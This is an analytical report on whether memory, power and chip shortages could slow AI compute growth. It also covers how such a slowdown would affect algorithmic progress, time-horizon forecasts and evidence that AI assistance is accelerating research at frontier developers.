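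Epoch AI expects Microsoft's Wisconsin site, the largest in its forecast, to reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. If nothing larger opens before then, the capacity of the largest site will take about 20 months to double instead of ten. Developers can spread most of their work over several sites, so this wouldn't necessarily slow the growth of total compute.

Power is also a problem for growth in the world's total computing capacity. OpenAI's compute grew 4.5-fold in 2025 while its power capacity grew 3.2-fold, so it got about 1.4 times as much compute from each watt. If the whole industry improved at that rate, growing compute 2.5-fold a year would need almost 1.8 times as much power each year as the year before.

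A projection by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, implies much slower growth. The agency's report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that electricity use at AI-focused data centres will triple between 2025 and 2030, or grow about 25% a year. If compute per watt also grows 1.4-fold a year, total compute would grow about 16-fold by 2030, compared with almost 100-fold if it grew 2.5-fold a year.

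The IEA's projection may be too low. The agency estimates that these data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled. Better efficiency explains only part of that difference. Some chips had not yet been installed at the end of the year, and others had run for only a few months, so the electricity figures lag behind chip sales.

In its November 2026 *World Energy Outlook*, the IEA projected that all data centres would use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, about twice as much as in 2025 (Asianet Newsable, 2026, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*). The IEA said slow grid connections and shortages of packaging, memory and power equipment were holding back growth. In the same outlook, it also stressed the "profound uncertainty" that the Hormuz crisis has created for energy (Evans, 2026, *IEA*).

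More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects worldwide are waiting for a grid connection, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. These include renewable power and storage as well as data centres, so the total is a poor measure of how much power AI needs. The IEA thinks grids could connect up to 1,600 gigawatts of these projects fairly soon with better equipment and more flexible rules, such as letting a data centre connect earlier if it agrees to use less power when the grid is strained.

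Some American developers avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating their own power from gas. Planned projects of this kind total 47 gigawatts, but only about a fifth have started clearing land or building, according to *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA (Kauf, 2026). A site without a grid connection also needs spare generators, so it has to install 30–70% more capacity than it uses. Turbines are also scarce after orders rose 70% in 2025. The IEA expects on-site gas to supply 15–27 gigawatts to data centres by 2030, compared with the 20 gigawatts that the 99 sites in Epoch AI's data can together use today.

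### Whether memory or power is the tighter limit

Memory currently seems to limit AI compute more than power does. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that new hardware took about three months to start earning money, and by the end of the year it took only weeks. If power were scarcer than memory, delivered chips would pile up waiting for electricity. Large customers have also offered SK hynix money for new production lines, which they would have little reason to do if they couldn't power more chips. This evidence comes from a few companies, and others may have idle chips.

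Developers also have more ways around a power shortage than around an HBM shortage. They can build where the grid has spare capacity, generate their own electricity or pay more for it. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the annual cost of Bernstein's Rubin site, counting depreciation and power, by only about 16%. Moving to another region doesn't help with HBM, because every AI chip designer outside China depends on the same three suppliers.

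Even so, power could become the main limit before the end of the decade. The IEA expects the HBM shortage to last at least until the end of 2027, and several new memory plants should be producing by the end of 2028. Kauf puts the waits for turbines, transformers and grid connections at roughly two to six years, so some developers that order power equipment today may still be waiting for it when more memory becomes available.

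## Forecasts of AI capability when computing grows more slowly

Algorithmic progress would keep AI improving even if shortages of memory or power slowed the growth of compute. Forecasters combine both sources of improvement in a measure called effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

If a developer trains a new model with twice as much compute as the last one, and better methods make each operation three times as useful, effective compute grows sixfold. With the old methods, the developer would have needed six times as much compute as for the last model to train an equally capable new one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that "algorithmic progress" is a slightly misleading name for these improvements, because they include better training data.

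A chip shortage directly slows the growth of training compute. Forecasts of a slowdown in AI progress depend heavily on how much the shortage would also slow efficiency gains.

### How fast methods are improving

The most useful recent estimate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Most tests of AI become too easy within a year or two, so the researchers first built a scale that works over a longer period. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests to fit one number for each model's ability and one for each test's difficulty. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

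They then had to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute, which is hard because newer models usually have both. Meta's Llama models helped, because each generation includes several models that share the same methods and data but took different amounts of compute. Ho and colleagues used this equation:

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much a model's ability improves with more compute, and b measures the quality of the methods. k averaged 0.168 across the three Llama generations, so ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 to a model's ability. Getting from GPT-4 to GPT-5 through compute alone would have taken roughly 500 times as much compute.

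Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing that by k, which is 0.168, and taking the exponential gives about six. Each year, developers therefore needed about a sixth as much training compute as the year before to reach a given ability.

The ability of the best models rose by 0.55 a year in total, and better methods account for a little over half of that. The rest corresponds to training compute growing about 4.5-fold a year, which is close to its actual growth. This makes the central estimate more believable, but it is still very uncertain. The Llama 2 models imply a fourfold yearly gain and the Llama 3.1 models a twentyfold one. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the second result but found no strong reason to exclude it.

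Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, made another estimate from the length of the software tasks that AI can complete:

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, models with the best methods | 9-fold | 3 to 40 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold | 2 to 37 |

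Some methods help only when a developer has a lot of compute. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced the LSTM in 2017–18, and its advantage grows with scale, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Some apparent algorithmic progress may therefore come from larger training runs, and it would shrink if those runs stopped growing.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this point but thinks it matters little, because developers probably measure their progress every few months and compute doesn't grow enough in that time to distort the result much. He would like developers to publish these measurements, since outsiders can only guess at how they are made.

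### Small training runs and large research budgets

Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published some of the company's data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He argues that better algorithms have produced most of the recent growth in capability, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of his post. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that number in a single training run.

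The word "most" leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), notes that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more.

Even so, 10²⁶ operations is not much for a company of Anthropic's size. Epoch AI assumes that an H100 can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and that training uses about 30% of that speed. At that rate, around 63,000 H100s could finish the run in two months. Anthropic had the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s in December 2025, so the run would have used about 5% of them.

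Kaplan also says that compute may be the most important resource for AI research. This can be true even if training runs are small, because developers use far more compute for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for doing well. Josh You of Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. Based on that work, Whitfill and colleagues assume in one calculation that training takes only a tenth of research compute.

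A developer short of chips could therefore protect its final training runs for a while by giving them a larger share of its compute. Epoch AI expected in 2025 that training runs might keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two this way, even if total compute grew more slowly.

A shortage could slow the search for better methods well before it reduced the size of the largest training run, because training could take up more of the research compute and leave a smaller share for experiments. Suppose that total research compute grows 2.5-fold a year, while training compute starts at a tenth of that total and grows fivefold a year. Training's share rises to 20% after one year, 40% after two and 80% after three. Compute for experiments grows 2.2-fold in the first year and 1.9-fold in the second, then falls by a sixth in the third.

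### How much better methods depend on chips

Researchers usually can't tell from theory whether a new training method will work. They test it on small models and then on larger ones, since a method that helps a small model may not help a large one. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* argues similarly from history that many of the basic ideas in AI date from the 1950s and 60s but weren't practical until there was enough computing power. This is good evidence that ideas alone weren't enough, but weaker evidence about how many experiments a modern developer needs.

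Good judgement about which experiments to run can save compute. But even a perfect researcher has to run some experiments, and the final test of a method at full scale takes a lot of compute, however well the researcher chose the method.

One way to represent the trade-off is a formula by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies how far AI speeds up AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives it as follows:

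software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling both research compute and labour doubles the speed of progress. Doubling only the compute raises the speed by 37%, and using ten times as much labour with the same compute makes progress about 3.5 times as fast. If a shortage halved a developer's research compute, the developer would need 76% more labour to maintain its previous pace.

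AI could supply research labour much faster than developers can hire human researchers, but AI agents also run on chips. A developer that depended on them would have to divide scarce compute between the agents and their experiments, so it could not treat labour and compute as separate supplies.

### What a slowdown could cost

The next table is an illustration, not a forecast. At first, compute grows fourfold a year, roughly the growth rate of Anthropic's compute spending, and algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold. Compute growth then falls to 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate of AI chip sales.

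| | Growth in compute | Growth in efficiency | Growth in effective compute | Time needed for a year's progress at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the slowdown | 4-fold | 6-fold | 24-fold | 12 months |
| Methods improve as fast as before | 2.5-fold | 6-fold | 15-fold | 14 months |
| Methods depend partly on compute | 2.5-fold | 4.2-fold | 10.5-fold | 16 months |
| Methods slow in proportion to compute | 2.5-fold | 3.3-fold | 8.2-fold | 18 months |

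The times come from ratios of logarithms because growth compounds each year. In the second row, for example, ln 24 ÷ ln 15 is 1.17, so the same advance takes 17% longer. In the last row, it takes 51% longer.

The third row uses two estimates for OpenAI that Whitfill and colleagues cite: labour matters about twice as much as compute in the search for better methods, and the company's staff grows 1.6-fold a year. If hiring continued at that rate while compute growth slowed, progress would take 35% longer.

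These differences look modest over one year but add up. Progress that would have taken five years at the old pace would take about ten months longer if methods kept improving at the same rate, and more than two and a half years longer if that improvement slowed in proportion to growth in computing.

If slower compute growth doesn't affect progress in methods, the delay would be 22% if efficiency grew 3.5-fold rather than the estimated sixfold, and 10% if it grew 50-fold. But if progress in methods slows in proportion to compute growth, the delay is 51% whatever its original speed. Learning how much research depends on experiments would therefore improve the forecast more than a better measurement of past algorithmic progress.

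### A forecast of longer tasks

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume that if computing grows more slowly, methods also improve more slowly, in proportion. They forecast the time horizon, a measure by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. An AI system's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

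In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and new methods get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. More experiments can make up for this, but only if the compute for them keeps growing. After a short adjustment, the result is simple:

growth rate of efficiency = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of experiment compute

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. If training and experiments keep the same shares of research compute, the time horizon's growth rate is also proportional to that of research compute. If research compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead of fourfold, the time horizon would double about every ten and a half months instead of every seven. Over five years, the tasks AI can complete would become about 50 times as long instead of 380 times.

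Whitfill and colleagues projected future compute from OpenAI's 2025 spending forecasts, in which growth slows from about 2028. On that projection, AI would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, four years later than if the old trend continued. For an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because AI reaches the easier ones before the slowdown has had much effect.

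They tested one part of the theory on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models, which come in several sizes. Ten times as much training compute made the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. A straight line on logarithmic scales fitted the results fairly well, though the trend flattened somewhat at the highest levels of compute. If the benefits of compute do diminish, the delays get much longer, and models can do week-long tasks at 50% reliability seven years late instead of two.

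The weakest assumption in the main forecast is that better methods depend only on compute and not on labour. As Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge, this rules out the possibility that AI researchers could keep speeding up progress on a fixed stock of chips. As a check, they added human staff to the model and found that halving the growth of compute would reduce the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The correction is small, but it assumes people do the research. AI that multiplied each researcher's work could make a far larger difference.

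### Forecasts in which AI speeds up research

The AI Futures Model, by the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, accounts for AI taking over more of AI research. In 2026, *Over eight months of progress in two* used it to explore what would happen if Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in April, marked the start of much faster progress. With the time horizon doubling every month and the other settings unchanged, the model predicted that an AI able to automate all AI research would arrive in January 2027.

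The calculation starts from a time horizon of 87 hours. Seven monthly doublings would bring it to about 11,000 hours by the end of 2026, or more than five years of full-time work. The analysis presents this as a thought experiment, and its author doubted that one-month doublings would continue. The calculation changes only the speed of progress, so it isn't a forecast of a chip shortage.

Both forecasts are hard to check against new time horizons because, according to *My picture of the present in AI*, METR's original tasks have become too easy to measure the best models properly at 50% reliability. The same analysis attributes perhaps 60–80% of AI progress to better algorithms, somewhat more than Ho and colleagues' figures imply.

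### Measured progress in 2026

AI has improved faster than older trends predicted. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared four measures of ability and found that progress on three of them sped up when reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, arrived. These models also improved two to three times as fast as models not trained to reason this way.

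The three measures that show faster progress mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily reward good work. The fourth, a machine learning test called WeirdML that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The first three may therefore overstate how quickly AI is improving at work that is harder to check.

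METR then studied one developer for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its researchers spent 11 weeks studying data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

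The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analyses the tests. It falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders cannot check some of the reasoning.

If METR is right, AI must have sped up researchers' work by much more than a factor of two. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasons that algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. The illustration above gives 2.8. Researchers' labour is only one input to better algorithms, and ideas get harder to find, so their work would have to speed up even more. Cotra estimates a speed-up of about ten times, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff report informally.

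Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, warns that the speed-up could compound, with better models accelerating the research that produces the next ones. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Few people expected such a large speed-up so soon. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

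Tadepalli thinks METR gives AI too much credit for Anthropic's acceleration. When a company's researchers become more productive, it has a good reason to give them more chips for experiments, because otherwise their ideas would have to wait to be tested. If Anthropic did this in proportion to the help it got from AI, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. This doesn't contradict METR's finding about training compute, because experiments use a separate and probably larger part of the budget. But it greatly changes what a shortage would do, because on Tadepalli's account Anthropic could not have sped up nearly as much without the extra chips.

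The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have caused the change. Anthropic's models had a similar change in late 2025. A simpler explanation may be that both companies gained from large-scale reinforcement learning, and Anthropic started later. If so, each company's rate of progress jumped once, and there is no reason to expect another jump.

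Kaplan's data show how much reinforcement learning can add to a model's ability. According to 机器之心, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text after their first stage of training, but GPT-4o scored 127 on the ability index that Anthropic uses and o3 scored 149. GPT-4.5 was clearly better than both at predicting text but scored lower than o3, at 137. The reinforcement learning behind these gains also needs many chips.

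On the same index, Anthropic's released models gained 10.5 points in the eight months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its unreleased models gained the same amount in three months, from August to November 2026. A few models aren't enough to establish a trend, but the difference is in the same direction as METR's finding.

Such comparisons also assume that one point on a capability scale always means the same amount of progress. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing scale of AI ability has equal units the way a thermometer does. Tests for acceleration can also give false alarms. When Ho and colleagues tried their own detection method on artificial data with no acceleration, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

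OpenAI and Anthropic could still take a larger share of the world's chips in 2026, so that year's progress, whether or not it doubled in speed, doesn't show what happens in a shortage. Forecasts of a slowdown are about the period when the two companies can no longer do that. Even then, progress may slow for reasons other than a lack of chips. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment.

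### How many people can use the best models

The best model could keep improving while a shortage of inference limited how many agents could run, or how long each could work.

Suppose that a developer has enough inference capacity to run a million agents with its best model. A year later it has a better one, which needs three times as much compute per agent because it is larger and reasons for longer. Meanwhile, better software has halved the compute that the old model needs. The number of agents then depends on how much capacity has grown:

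| Growth in inference capacity | Agents using the new model | Agents using the old model |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 1.3 million | 8 million |
| 2.5-fold | 830,000 | 5 million |
| 1.5-fold | 500,000 | 3 million |

Each column assumes that all the capacity goes to one model. Even in the bottom row, last year's ability becomes much more widely available, but fewer agents can use the best model than a year before. The numbers are invented, but the pattern resembles Zhu's finding that the price of a given quality has been halving each year while the cost of completing a task has stopped falling.

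Test scores don't show whether a shortage of computing capacity is limiting how much people can use AI. Testing a model on a few thousand problems takes little capacity, so its score could set a record while most customers waited for access or paid for a weaker model. A forecast of when AI will complete month-long tasks likewise doesn't cover how many of them it could do at once. That number matters more than the date for estimating AI's effect on jobs or the economy.

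A shortage could also widen the gap between public models and those developers use internally. Anthropic already uses an unreleased model that scores 186.3 on its index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best public model. If AI agents speed up research as much as METR believes, an hour of inference may be worth more to the developer than to a customer, so the company might keep more of its capacity for its own use.

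Outsiders have had little information about these choices. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate compute and how much of their research is done by AI. Regularly published figures would show whether a developer was responding to a shortage by cutting experiments or limiting what customers could use.

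A severe shortage of inference capacity would eventually affect the best models too, because reinforcement learning needs the same memory bandwidth as serving customers. Developers can prioritise training for a time, but they need revenue from customers to pay for the next chips.
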